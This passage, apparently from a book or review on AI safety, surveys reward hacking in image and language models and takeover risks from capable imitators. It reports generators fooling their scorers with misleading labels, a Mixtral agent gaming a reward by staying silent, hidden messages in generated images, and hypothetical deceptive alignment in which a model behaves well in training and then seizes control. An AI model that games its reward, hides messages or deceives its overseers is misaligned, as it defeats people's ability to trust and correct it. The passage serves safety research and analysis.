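Black and colleagues provide the clearest case of an image generator exploiting its scorer. They treated each step of a diffusion model's noise removal as an action and used reinforcement learning to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 for four different rewards. The first reward favored small image files, and the second favored large ones. The third was the score from a program trained on 176,000 human ratings of images. For the fourth, a vision model called LLaVA described each picture, and the reward measured how close the description was to the original request.

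This last reward worked well for animals doing human activities, such as washing dishes. But when the requests specified a number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The writing misled LLaVA about how many turtles there were, so the picture received a high reward despite showing the wrong number.

A user who asked for six cats would notice the trick immediately. Likelihood training would not have encouraged it, since people who set out to draw six turtles don't usually draw eight and write misspelled labels above them. The trick raised the score only because the scorer was better at reading text than at counting. This is a small version of Taylor's example of a robot that takes the reward button.

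Other rewards produced different failures. The generator trained for large files eventually filled its pictures with noise, which is hard to compress. The project page for *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* reports that training for any of the rewards destroys all meaningful content if it goes on long enough. The researchers therefore looked through the saved versions of each model and picked the last one before the pictures deteriorated. This works as long as a person can see the deterioration, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that stopping early leaves the cause in place.

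Black and colleagues also noticed that nearly all the pictures of animals doing human activities became more like cartoons, although nobody had rewarded this. They suggest that the generator may have been following a pattern in its original training data, if people usually draw such scenes as cartoons. Alternatively, it may have been adapting to LLaVA, which judged the pictures, if LLaVA recognises cartoons more easily.

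### Adding a second judge

Scorers have improved since 2023, but generators still exploit them. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with four different rewards: a preference scorer, an object detector, a language model that checks pictures against their captions, and a combination of the first two. The preference scorer led to garish colours, and the detector and the language model led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. With every reward, the generator drew malformed figures and objects, such as a person's body with a bear's head, duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets.

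Hong and colleagues then tested whether scorers could recognise these defects. They collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same requests, one sound and one visibly malformed, and counted a tie as half right. The preference scorer chose the sound picture 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, since it counts a bent racket as a racket. The best of the eight existing scorers got 68%.

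The paper's remedy is an additional scorer, ArtifactReward, whose score is the probability that a vision model answers "no" when asked whether the picture contains anything unrealistic. A program improved the wording of the question by trying it on about 200 labelled pictures. ArtifactReward got 80% of the pairs right. The table shows how GPT-4o rated pictures from two sizes of Janus-Pro, trained with the preference scorer alone or with both scorers.

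| | Fit to the request | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, before training | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Preference scorer | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Both scorers | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Large model, before training | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Preference scorer | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Both scorers | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The second scorer made the pictures more realistic but somewhat less beautiful. Exploitation also doesn't fully explain the results, because the preference scorer alone improved the small model on all three measures. Only the large model became less realistic, perhaps because it was better to begin with and had less room for real improvement. An imperfect scorer can therefore help a weak generator and harm a stronger one.

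ArtifactReward still scores the malformed picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and GPT-4o, which supplied the ratings, is also an automatic judge with faults. Further training could teach a generator to produce defects that both miss. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports that a moderate penalty for moving away from the original model also reduces exploitation early in training.

### Human faults and judges' faults

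Neither imitation nor reward modelling removes human faults. An imitator reproduces the miscounts and stereotypes in its data, and flawed demonstrations can affect its behaviour well beyond the task they came from. A reward model also learns from people, and InstructGPT's results on bias suggest that ranking answers does not remove prejudices the judges miss or don't mind. Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences a system should learn.

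With more training, an imitator comes to miscount cats about as often as people do, and developers can estimate that rate from the drawings they already have. A generator trained for a score produces more of whatever the scorer overrates, and may make pictures that nobody has drawn and the scorer has never been tested on. Its mistakes are therefore harder to predict from the data.

How much this matters depends on how well the judge can spot errors. Anyone can count six cats, so for the counting book a little preference training is clearly better than faithful imitation of people who lose count. But the crowdworkers who compared small chatbots with ChatGPT often missed factual errors in confident, well-organised answers. If such people supply the comparisons, training will reward confidence and good organisation even when the answers are wrong.

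Developers can also use the judge only to choose among an imitator's drawings, as in Zhang and Liu's comparison. The imitator then draws every picture without any pressure to score well with the judge. A judge that can be fooled by written words would still pick "sixx ttutttas" if it turned up, but the imitator would hardly ever produce it. Choosing among eight drawings takes eight times as much computation as making one, and the method can't supply a cup to the left of an umbrella if the imitator never draws one.

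## Holding an agent close to a model of a trusted human

Developers who want more than a choice among an imitator's drawings can train it for the judge's score and penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. They start from a base model that predicts what people would do, and use reinforcement learning to turn a copy of it into an agent that seeks reward. The agent's objective is

average reward − β · KL(agent‖base)

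β sets the penalty for departing from the base model. When β is zero, this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and when it is very large, the agent remains an imitator.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) works out the best possible agent under this objective. If an output x earns the reward r(x), the agent produces it with probability

base(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a base model asked for six cats draws the right number 20% of the time. In 0.01% of its pictures, it draws the wrong number under a label that misleads the judge. The judge gives 1 to a correct picture, 1.2 to a mislabelled one and 0 to any other mistake.

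| | Right number | Misleading label | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 0.01% | 79.99% |
| Agent, β = 0.2 | 97.2% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Agent, β = 0.05 | 97.3% | 2.7% | almost none |
| Agent, β = 0.02 | 8.3% | 91.7% | almost none |

With a strong enough penalty, the agent gets nearly all the benefit of the reward and rarely uses the trick. If the base model never used the trick, the penalty for using it would be infinite whatever the value of β, so the agent wouldn't use it either. This is because the KL divergence is taken in this order, the same one Christiano's copycat needed.

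Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all cutting-edge language models were trained with such a penalty, but their concern is with much more capable agents. An agent that could permanently secure almost the highest possible reward would probably do it by taking control of the reward, like the robot in Taylor's talk that seizes the button. It would then have to stop people from taking control back. So Cohen and colleagues want the penalty at least to prevent the agent from getting close to the maximum reward.

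Other penalties are worse. If developers limited the total variation distance between the agent and the base model to 0.01, the agent could, 1% of the time, do something no human would do. In the preprint of the paper, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the base model matches the human perfectly.

### When the base model only predicts the human

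The KL penalty would work well if the base model matched the trusted human exactly, but likelihood training barely penalises the model for giving a probability of 1% to a harmful action that the human never takes.

The base model would take that action once in a hundred times, so an agent that always takes it has a KL(agent‖base) of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which may be within the agent's KL limit. But KL(agent‖human) is infinite, because the human would never take the action. The agent can look for such actions and take them every time.

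A better predictor might seem to solve this by giving harmful actions almost no probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal predictor can't do so in unfamiliar situations. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A Bayesian predictor considers many models of the human. It gives each one a weight, which depends on a starting weight and on how well the model has predicted the human so far, and averages their predictions.
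2. For every model, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before. After the event, the twin predicts that the human will do whatever earns nearly the highest reward.
3. The model and its twin have predicted the past equally well, so no amount of past data favours one over the other.
4. The twin started with a lower weight only because its description is longer. In the version of Bayesian prediction that the proof uses, called Solomonoff induction, the models are computer programs and each extra bit halves a program's starting weight.
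5. If the twins need Δ extra bits, then at the moment the event happens the predictor gives reward-seeking behaviour a weight of at least 2^(−Δ). An agent can switch to that behaviour at a total cost of no more than Δ · ln 2 nats.

The extra bits have to describe the event, the reward and a search for actions that earn it, but nothing about the human, so Δ can be fairly small even when human behaviour is very complicated.

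Suppose the extra instructions take 1,000 bits. The predictor's weight on reward-seeking would be too small for anyone to notice by sampling from it, yet switching to reward-seeking would add at most 693 nats to the agent's divergence from the base model. If the limit on divergence grew by 0.001 nats per action, it would reach 693 nats after 693,000 actions, during which the agent could imitate the base model and wait for something new to happen. The switch adds this divergence only once, however long the agent then seeks reward.

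More training data helps surprisingly little. Once the human has lived through an event and behaved normally, the models that predicted otherwise lose their weight, but other events have not yet happened. One example is the arrival of the billionth step, which a program can describe in very few bits. Cohen and colleagues prove that as time passes, the complexity of the simplest event yet to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous training sets.

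The theorem shows that a policy with high reward and a low penalty exists. That policy is dangerous only if the reward is so faulty that the highest scores require harmful behaviour, and an agent could use it only if it were capable of finding it. Solomonoff induction cannot be computed exactly, but Cohen and colleagues treat it as an idealisation of careful, open-minded reasoning, and think its failure should worry us about systems that come closer to it. Because a neural network might not spread its probability over simple behaviours in the same way, they also ran an experiment.

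### A teacher who says nothing

The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's lines and an agent wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a second model rated how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. Mixtral also served as the agent's base model.

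Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per token, the usual practice. The penalty stopped restraining the agent when it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty high enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore designed the agent so that its divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation could not exceed a budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

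The agents learned to say nothing. The student often said nothing in return, and the rating model scored an empty reply as neutral, 0.5. Because silent exchanges use few tokens, many fit into one conversation. The 20-nat agents also changed from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges.

Most of the agent's divergence from Mixtral came at the start. Mixtral gives a silent teacher low probability at first, but after several blank lines it predicts more of them, so the agent could continue with almost no further divergence. A 10-nat budget was too small to ensure that every reply was empty, but the agents with that budget used nearly all of it trying.

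GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the one from the model with less reward training.

| | Mixtral over 10-nat agent | Mixtral over 20-nat agent | 10-nat over 20-nat agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 84.7% | 88.7% | 82.3% |
| More complex or unpredictable | 71.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". They conclude that the agent probably differs more from people than from the model of people. They are guessing about the training data rather than measuring it. Web text may include blank forms and broken transcripts, in which case some of the agent's silence could be imitation.

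They also doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens without changing the total budget, which halved the divergence from Mixtral allowed per token. Even with this tighter limit, empty lines were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat ones, since more of the conversation came after the switch to silence. Developers who watch only the average divergence per token could therefore miss a large change in behaviour.

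Cohen and colleagues say that the systems they used were too weak to show the exact failure the theorem describes. Silence is a simple behaviour, but its simplicity doesn't come from earning a high reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal policies have short descriptions. The experiment does support the rest of the argument, since the agent found a simple behaviour that the base model had not ruled out and made it habitual. Their caveat is about Mixtral and the training they could run in 2024, and language models have become far more capable since.

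### An imitator that asks when unsure

Averaging over plausible models of the human gives a harmful action some probability even if only one of the models does. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* instead gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

In Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's method, the imitator uses a threshold, α, to select the plausible models of the demonstrator. Before each action, it ranks its models by current weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It updates the weights using only actions that the demonstrator chose.

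For instance, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 and α is 0.05, the imitator keeps the first three models and drops the fourth, which would have needed a weight of 0.05.

Suppose two models remain, and the next stroke in a drawing of a cat will be either an ear or a whisker.

| | Ear | Whisker | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

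The imitator would never ask if the two models agreed exactly, and would always ask if one put all its probability on an ear and the other put all of its on a whisker.

If the first model is the true one, the demonstrator answers "whisker" 30% of the time when asked. The next stroke is then a whisker with probability 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.36, compared with 0.3 if the demonstrator had drawn alone. In general, as long as the true model is among those kept, asking with probability q raises the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1 + q, so an action the demonstrator never takes still has probability zero. But these factors multiply over a sequence of actions, and ten factors of 1.2 come to about 6, so the imitator needs to ask less and less often.

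### The theorems and the travel agency

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove five main results about this imitator:

- The imitator asks less and less often. If you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the expected total is finite. The imitator may never stop asking altogether, but the probability tends to zero.
- The true model probably never drops out. If its starting weight is w, it stays among the models the imitator keeps at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w.
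- If the true model stays in, the imitator's probabilities converge to the demonstrator's.
- In that case, KL(imitator‖demonstrator) over the whole history of t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step tends to zero.
- Events that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge also remain unlikely with the imitator in charge.

The last two results require that the world react to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. This condition fails if, for example, a client treats an email differently because a machine wrote it.

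Unlike the guarantees for behaviour cloning and DAgger, the fifth result does not assume a limit on how much harm a mistake can do, because the theorem concerns only the probability of that harm. However, as an event becomes rarer under the demonstrator, the theorem's limit on its probability under the imitator falls slowly, in proportion to a power of a logarithm.

In the toy problem about restaurant recommendations, the demonstrator works at a travel agency and has three clients. For each request she makes four yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian food. She says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature. Three clients and four features give 12 probabilities, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of her.

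A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right one. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single recommendation of a restaurant without one. No client quit in 20 runs. Clients make requests at only three eighths of the 32,768 steps, and the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions, roughly 4% of the number of requests.

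Cohen, Hutter and Nanda set α to 10⁻¹⁴. If every model has the same starting weight, the true model has at most about a five in a billion chance of ever dropping out. But the theorem's limit on the total of the cubed probabilities is then about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is far too large to be useful for a run of 32,768 steps. The theorem shows only that the imitator will eventually ask rarely, so the evidence that it asks rarely enough to be practical in this example comes from the simulation.

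### Using the cautious imitator as the base

Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the base model for an agent that seeks reward. If the true model of the human is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. KL divergence uses the ratio of the agent's probabilities to the base model's, and lower base probabilities make that ratio larger, so KL(agent‖base) is at least as large as KL(agent‖human). An agent within 10 nats of the base model is therefore also within 10 nats of the human.

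Suppose two equally weighted models give a harmful action probabilities of 1% and 0%. A Bayesian average gives it 0.5%, so an agent could take the action with certainty at a KL divergence of ln 200, or about 5.3 nats. The cautious base model gives it 0%, so no finite limit on KL divergence would allow the agent to take it. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

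If the models disagree enough, every available action can have a probability close to zero, so no action fits within the agent's budget. Cohen and colleagues therefore allow the agent to refuse to act, and would ideally have it ask a human instead. They also accept that keeping the agent this close to human behaviour limits its ability. It could still be better than people at many tasks, but they don't claim that it would reach the highest performance possible.

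### What the guarantee assumes

All this depends on the true demonstrator being among the models. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this is often unrealistic, since any computational model of a person will be wrong in some way. If every model assigns a 5% probability to something the person never does, the lowest probability is also 5%, and the models' agreement on it gives the imitator no reason to ask. They hope the imitator will rarely do anything terrible if the best available model rarely does, which they call plausible but have not proved.

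Even with the true model on the list, developers have to choose α, which should be a few orders of magnitude below the true model's starting weight, and they don't know that weight. The true model may drop out if α is too high, while a lower α keeps more unlikely models in consideration and makes the imitator ask the demonstrator more often. Having the demonstrator choose all the actions at first is a partial remedy, since it usually raises the true model's weight before the imitator acts alone.

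The human must also be available for as long as the system runs, and must answer each question before the system acts. This is easy for a travel agency that handles a few requests a day. But if a thousand copies of an agent each took one action a second and asked about one action in a thousand, somebody would have to answer a question every second.

Some need for help seems unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking a human mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a system could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are not catastrophic, the rate of asking and the shortfall in safety can both fall to zero.

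In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to systems that must also earn a high reward. Their system asks its mentor for help when a situation is unlike any it has encountered, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. It eventually performs nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even though it can't undo its mistakes. However, it needs a good measure of similarity, and its guarantee improves very slowly if situations differ in many ways. If they vary along ten dimensions, halving the guaranteed average shortfall relative to the mentor takes about four million times as many steps.

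The remaining assumption is that the computation is feasible. The toy problem was manageable because it had only half a million models, which split into 12 separate features. A list of all programs that run in a reasonable time would cover far more of human behaviour, but nobody could work through it for a real task.

### Approximations that can run

For real language models, developers could replace the list of all plausible models with an ensemble of a few separately trained networks. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe could happen, they would want a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility. A few networks with similar training may share a mistake, and then none would assign the low probability that the method needs.

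The guarantee also depends on not rescaling the lowest probabilities. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a method that takes the lowest probability from several language models and then rescales the results to add up to one. In the cat example, 0.5 and 0.3 would become 0.625 and 0.375. This would leave no probability for asking, and the imitator would draw a whisker more often than the first model does, so the guarantee would fail if that model is the true one.

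The algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) keeps the remainder as a chance of giving no answer. It picks one of k models at random and draws an output from it. It accepts that output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After R failed attempts it gives no answer. With s = 1 and R = 1, this is the same rule as the asking imitator's, and the two models of the cat drawing would again give 0.5, 0.3 and a 0.2 chance of no answer. Kalai and colleagues developed the algorithm from earlier work on copyright, not as an approximation of that imitator.

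The probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. If two of three models each produce a harmful output once in a million times and R is 4, the limit is four in a million, whatever the third model does. Nobody has to know which models are safe or be able to recognise harm in an output.

This offers some protection against the hidden messages that no distinguisher can detect. Kalai and colleagues tested 30 requests on three sources of pictures, two ordinary and one that hid a 20-digit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. With s = 2, their algorithm never returned such a picture. It gave no answer to 37% of the requests when R was 1, but answered all of them when R was 4.

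The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same image generator, so they agreed completely about which pictures were likely. With only 30 requests, the true rate of hidden numbers could also still be as high as 12%. Separately trained language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text, and the algorithm would then almost never answer. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better for short or tightly specified answers, such as yes or no. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that the protection also weakens sharply if an attacker controls the unsafe models, and proposes identifying and excluding those models.

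Another approach keeps the list of plausible models but uses it only to check an agent's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers theories of how the world works instead of models of a human. It proves that the true theory probably stays among the plausible ones, so the highest chance of harm from a proposed action under any of them is an upper limit on the true chance. A system could block any action whose limit is too high. It would not need a demonstrator to answer questions, but it would still need the true theory on its list.

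## Would a capable imitator of humans be safe?

A plain imitator cannot ask a demonstrator questions, so its safety depends entirely on how similar it is to people. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that this similarity is probably enough to prevent human extinction.

### The argument and its scope

Their argument is short:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, to the point of leaving everyone else defenceless.
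2. If people did gain such control, very few of them would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.
5. So an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction.

Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who claims a capable imitator of humans would be unsafe has to make every step of their argument plausible, because the training pushes the system towards a safe target.

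The claim is about extinction, so it could be true of an imitator that commits fraud or helps a dictator. It also covers only systems trained purely to imitate. Cohen and Hutter think agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term could well cause extinction, and they want regulators to restrict those agents without placing the same burden on imitators.

This is consistent with the theorem by Cohen, Hutter and others that even an ideal predictor of humans gives some probability to reward-seeking behaviour. That probability can be so small that an imitator, which samples its actions from the predictions, will never show the behaviour in practice. The theorem's warning applies to agents that search for reward.

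The fourth premise is the most open to doubt, because likelihood training barely penalises an imitator that does something inhuman 1% of the time. But random mistakes alone wouldn't lead to a takeover. Suppose that taking control requires 100 particular actions that no person would take, and the imitator has a 1% chance of taking each one by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of taking all 100 is 10⁻²⁰⁰. A takeover would need mistakes with a common cause, such as a part of the system that pursues a goal of its own.

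Cohen and Hutter discuss six opposing arguments, most of which propose such a cause. They rewrote all six because some of the originals are only a few sentences long and others have gaps.

### A planner inside the predictor

Two of the arguments come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. *Dreams of friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Applied to an imitator, its argument is that predicting a person well sometimes requires the system to decide what to think about. These decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with all of humanity's resources, so the part of the system that makes the decisions will try to take control of those resources.

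Cohen and Hutter call this part the subagent and ask what it would believe its decisions affect. In a simple model, its decisions affect only the computation, which ends when the computer outputs the prediction. In a more complicated model, they also affect the outside world, because the computer is a physical object on Earth. Both models fit everything the subagent has observed, since engineers build computers so that a calculation doesn't affect its surroundings until it produces an output. A subagent that prefers simple explanations would therefore use the first model and have no reason to look for ways to influence the world.

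One could object that a good predictor of people needs a detailed model of the Earth anyway, including the computer. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a model contains only what the subagent actually does. To choose between decisions, the subagent has to work out what would happen if it did something else, and for that it needs an extra rule that connects each possible decision to the state of one particular machine.

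This argument is good for a predictor that has learned only from records of people, but somewhat weaker for a language model, because the training text explains how language models work and includes earlier models' writing and people's reactions to it. The extra rule is still an addition, but the data already contains much of it.

Yudkowsky also argued, in a 2023 tweet that Cohen and Hutter quote in their references, that a system able to simulate a human doing mathematics, or working out the means to an end, must contain the ability to do those things. Cohen and Hutter add the step that the part of the system that plans would find that its best plan is to gain control over humans, and would carry it out.

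They reply that an imitator has to simulate human planning, and that humans plan fairly well but a bit lazily, without trying to use every resource within reach. They also point out that making a plan is different from carrying it out. A planning routine takes in a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what each action does, and outputs a plan. If the goal is to manufacture computers, the plan may involve sending emails and spending money from a bank account. But the routine only writes the plan into the computer's memory, and something else would have to send the emails.

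The reply refutes the added step but not the tweet's own claim. A good imitator of people who plan does have the ability to plan, and later training could redirect that ability to other goals.

### Stories and simulated worlds

Another argument comes from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen. In it, an AI that imitates human text comes to treat its recent output as part of a story about a superintelligent AI. It continues that story, as it would any other text, by taking over the world. Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

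Cohen and Hutter doubt that an imitator would reach this belief unless somebody deliberately gave it the opening of such a story. If somebody did, it would continue the story as a human author would. Human authors can write about a character taking over the world, but they don't know how to do it themselves, so their stories don't contain a workable plan. Writing such a story in a document connected to the internet would have no effect on the real world.

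The reply assumes that the imitator predicts a human author. Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a powerful predictor might instead predict an AI author, whose plan might be better than a novelist's. The reply also doesn't rule out lesser harm. A system with access to someone's email could do a lot of damage by playing a villain whose plans are no better than a person's.

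The strangest of the six comes from Paul Christiano's 2016 essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?* It concerns a predictor that considers a huge range of possible explanations for its data. One of them is a simulated universe whose intelligent inhabitants suspect that someone is using their universe to make predictions. They broadcast sequences of data that might match the predictor's data. If one matches, the predictor treats their universe as a plausible explanation, and they can insert a few well-timed "mistakes" that serve their own interests. Cohen and Hutter compare these beings to the demon that Descartes imagined might be deceiving him.

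The dispute is about how complicated this explanation is. The beings have no access to our world, so they must guess which data to broadcast. Christiano suggested that they would choose at random among worlds that are important and open to influence. Cohen and Hutter answer that it is simpler to leave out the beings and suppose that the data come from a random world of that kind. Both explanations must then specify which world it is and where in it the data come from, so these details don't favour the explanation that includes the beings.

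Suppose describing the beings and their decision to broadcast takes 20 more bits than describing that class of worlds directly. Solomonoff induction halves an explanation's starting weight for each extra bit, so the explanation involving the beings starts with about a millionth of the weight of the simpler one.

Cohen and Hutter report that they struggled to get Christiano to clarify this point. He thinks the argument is only possibly correct for the AI systems people will actually build. The argument is also doubtful in practice because it is about an ideal predictor with unlimited computation, and a neural network that does a fixed amount of computation for each word cannot simulate a civilisation.

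### Learning to plan without human limits

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that because people plan, a system that predicts their decisions well should end up with something close to their planning process. The match probably won't be exact, so the system could become a planner with the wrong aims, and it might seek power to achieve them. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, or care only up to a point about getting more of what they want, and the imitator may learn to plan without these limits.

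Cohen and Hutter restate this as the claim that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator may learn the first instead. The original post's argument is broader because it applies to any planner that differs from the human one, not only a perfect one. But when Cohen proposed imitation as a safe route to advanced AI in *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 discussion on the forum LessWrong, Krueger explained that his worry was superhuman planning, because it is presumably simpler than human planning.

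Cohen and Hutter reply that the data rule out the optimal planner. If the optimal way to achieve almost anything is to take over the world first, then no human has ever behaved optimally. A shopkeeper who wants more customers might just put up a sign. Even people who try very hard, such as engineers who make ever smaller computer chips, are easy to distinguish from a planner that would seize all available resources to ensure success. A model could still predict that people plan optimally in a few special situations and like humans everywhere else, but it would be more complicated than a model that predicts they always plan like humans.

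Data can settle this quickly. Suppose the unlimited planner takes 10 fewer bits to describe than the human planner, so it starts with about 1,000 times the weight, and that whenever the two would decide differently, it gives the human's actual choice half the probability that the human planner does. After ten such decisions the two have equal weight, and after 30 the human planner has about a million times the weight of the unlimited one.

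Only decisions on which the two planners differ count towards this. If the recordings show only people stacking blocks, with no chance to do anything else, an unlimited planner might stack the blocks in much the same way. The reply is therefore much stronger for a system trained on a broad record of human life than for one trained on a single task.

Krueger called a version of this reply "a very good argument" in *Just Imitate Humans?* but was not sure it was decisive. He had in mind a neural network, which doesn't weigh a list of explanations and, he suggested, may learn in sudden steps. It might first discover that people plan, and only later learn the limits and shortcuts that make their planning human. In between, there could be a dangerous period in which it plans without those limits.

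The danger during training depends on the method. In likelihood training and behaviour cloning, the network only predicts what people did, and its predictions don't affect the world until developers deploy it. DAgger and training against a distinguisher require the half-trained imitator to act. That is harmless in a drawing program, but it might not be if the imitator is learning to copy an engineer and has access to real machines.

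Krueger listed objections to his own argument. Mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless, and developers could restrict the network so that it can't learn to plan. He said he was quite uncertain how much the problem mattered.

One reply in the comments on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* uses a distinguisher to defend imitation. If the human could take over the AI laboratory by force but never does, a distinguisher wouldn't have to be very capable to detect that an imitator with a weapon wasn't behaving like that human. Subtler ways of taking control would be harder to detect, so the distinguisher might need access to the imitator's internal workings. Krueger answered that he didn't expect anyone to achieve indistinguishable imitation in time, and that he was concerned with the imitators people would actually build in the coming decades.

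### An imitator that waits for deployment

The last of the six arguments says that an imitator could behave perfectly in training because it has a reason to. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility, called deceptive alignment, in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). As Cohen and Hutter apply it to imitation, it goes like this:

1. A network that predicts people well might simply simulate how a person would behave and report the result.
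2. Another network might contain a subagent with a goal of its own, which controls the output.
3. The subagent knows that it is part of a program on Earth, that bad imitation in training will lead to changes in its parameters, and that its outputs will affect the world after deployment.
4. It therefore imitates people well during training, so that its goal survives.
5. After deployment, it takes control.

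Both networks get the same score in training, so the score gives developers no way to tell them apart.

Cohen and Hutter object that the 2019 paper's examples involve reinforcement learning and so are weak evidence about imitators. Hubinger told them he thinks the argument applies to any kind of machine learning. He and his colleagues claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen.

The main replies concern the third and fourth steps. Training selects a subagent only for its help in predicting people. To help, the subagent needs to understand how its choices affect the current computation, but it doesn't need to know that anything continues after the next parameter update, or to represent itself as the same agent before and after that update. Cohen and Hutter point out that existing planning programs work without any representation of their own identity. The argument therefore assumes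 a subagent with much more machinery than it needs to help with prediction.

Even if such a subagent appeared, Cohen and Hutter think training would gradually remove it. Some other part of the network has to compute what a human would do. During training, the subagent's only useful work is to approve that part's answer every time, which is trivial. The subagent's parameters would be more useful if they helped with the prediction, for instance by spotting exceptions, so training will tend to change them. The subagent can't prevent this by behaving well, because it can only choose whether to approve the answer, which gives it almost no control over how thousands or millions of parameters change.

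The two parts might also share parameters. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that has learned to identify the subject of a picture and the artist of a piece of music. If developers then train it only on pictures, its ability to identify musical artists will fade.

They admit that this is not "a knockdown argument", because it depends on the design of the network. The speed at which training wears the subagent away also matters. If the subagent approves the human answer 99.9% of the time, its refusals raise the network's loss by about 0.001 nats per prediction, and if it always approves, they add nothing. In that case, the only remaining pressure to remove the subagent is the small gain from using its parameters for something better, which may be too weak to remove it before training ends. On the other hand, nothing in imitation training rewards the network for building such a subagent.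 The argument therefore gives a reason not to treat a good training score as proof of safety, but little reason to expect deception.

### What people would do with such power

The safety argument's first premise, that no human has taken control of humanity, is true, but perhaps only because no human has been able to. Many people have tried to conquer as much as they could. The historical record therefore doesn't show what people would do if they had the ability. A capable imitator might have it, since developers could run thousands of copies at many times human speed.

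The argument then depends mostly on the second premise, that very few people would accept extinction. This premise seems right, and it is enough for the conclusion as Cohen and Hutter state it. But it doesn't rule out a permanent dictatorship, which some people would probably choose if they could.

The safety of a capable imitator depends largely on whom it imitates. If it imitates one carefully chosen person, all its copies share that person's character, including any flaws. If it imitates everyone who has written on the internet, it will sometimes imitate cruel or reckless people. Suppose one writer in 1,000 would abuse great power, and the system imitates a randomly chosen writer in each conversation. Over a million conversations, it would imitate such people about 1,000 times.

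In *Just Imitate Humans?*, the researcher Wei Dai raised the related worry that humans themselves may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. A decent person who has never had much power might behave badly if they suddenly gained a lot of it, or if they had to work without a break for what seemed like centuries. A perfect imitator would behave just as badly, and an imperfect one would have to guess what the person would do, because its data contain no examples of people in these situations.

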